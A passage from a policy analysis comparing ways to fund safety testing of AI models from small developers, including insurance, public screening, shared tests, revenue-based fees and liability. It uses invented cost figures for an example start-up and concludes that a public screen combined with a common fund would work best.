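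A harmless model would be much cheaper to insure if the insurer could recognise it. At a 0.02% chance of the same harm, the basic premium would be only $20,000. But to tell the two models apart, the insurer would probably require some of the tests that lawmakers had dropped. It would also have few past losses to learn from, and private insurers can't cover a disaster of unlimited size. American nuclear operators deal with a similar problem by buying private insurance and contributing to a shared pool after a serious accident. The law limits their total liability, so the public still bears part of the risk of the worst accidents.

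### Comparing the options

The table uses the start-up with $1 million in revenue and the invented examples above.

| Option | Evidence kept | Cost to the small developer | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing | All of it, and sometimes more, but only for a few models | Staff time | Up to several million dollars a model |
| Relying on a similar model | Most of it, if the models really are alike | Cheap tests and a written comparison | Checking the claims |
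| Screening first | 90% as many dangerous models found as with full tests for all | $26,000, plus $300,000 if flagged | $34.8 million a year if the public pays for the full tests |
| Shared tests | Most of it, unless developers train for the tests | Running the tests | Building and updating the tests |
| Travelling assessors | Less than an embedded team would find | $25,000, plus staff time | The same $25,000 instead, if subsidised |
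| Fees that rise with revenue | All of it, if the fees pay for the tests | $1,000 at a rate of 0.1% | Little, because large developers pay |
| Liability alone | Very little before harm occurs | Nothing unless harm occurs | Any harm the company can't pay for |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever insurers require | About $1.3 million | Harm above the insured amount |

Combining a screen run by a public institute with a common fund would probably work best. The start-up could pay $26,000 for the screen and $1,000 towards the fund, a total of 2.7% of its revenue. If the screen flagged its model, the fund would pay for the full tests. Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws require a screen for models below their compute thresholds, so lawmakers would have to add one.
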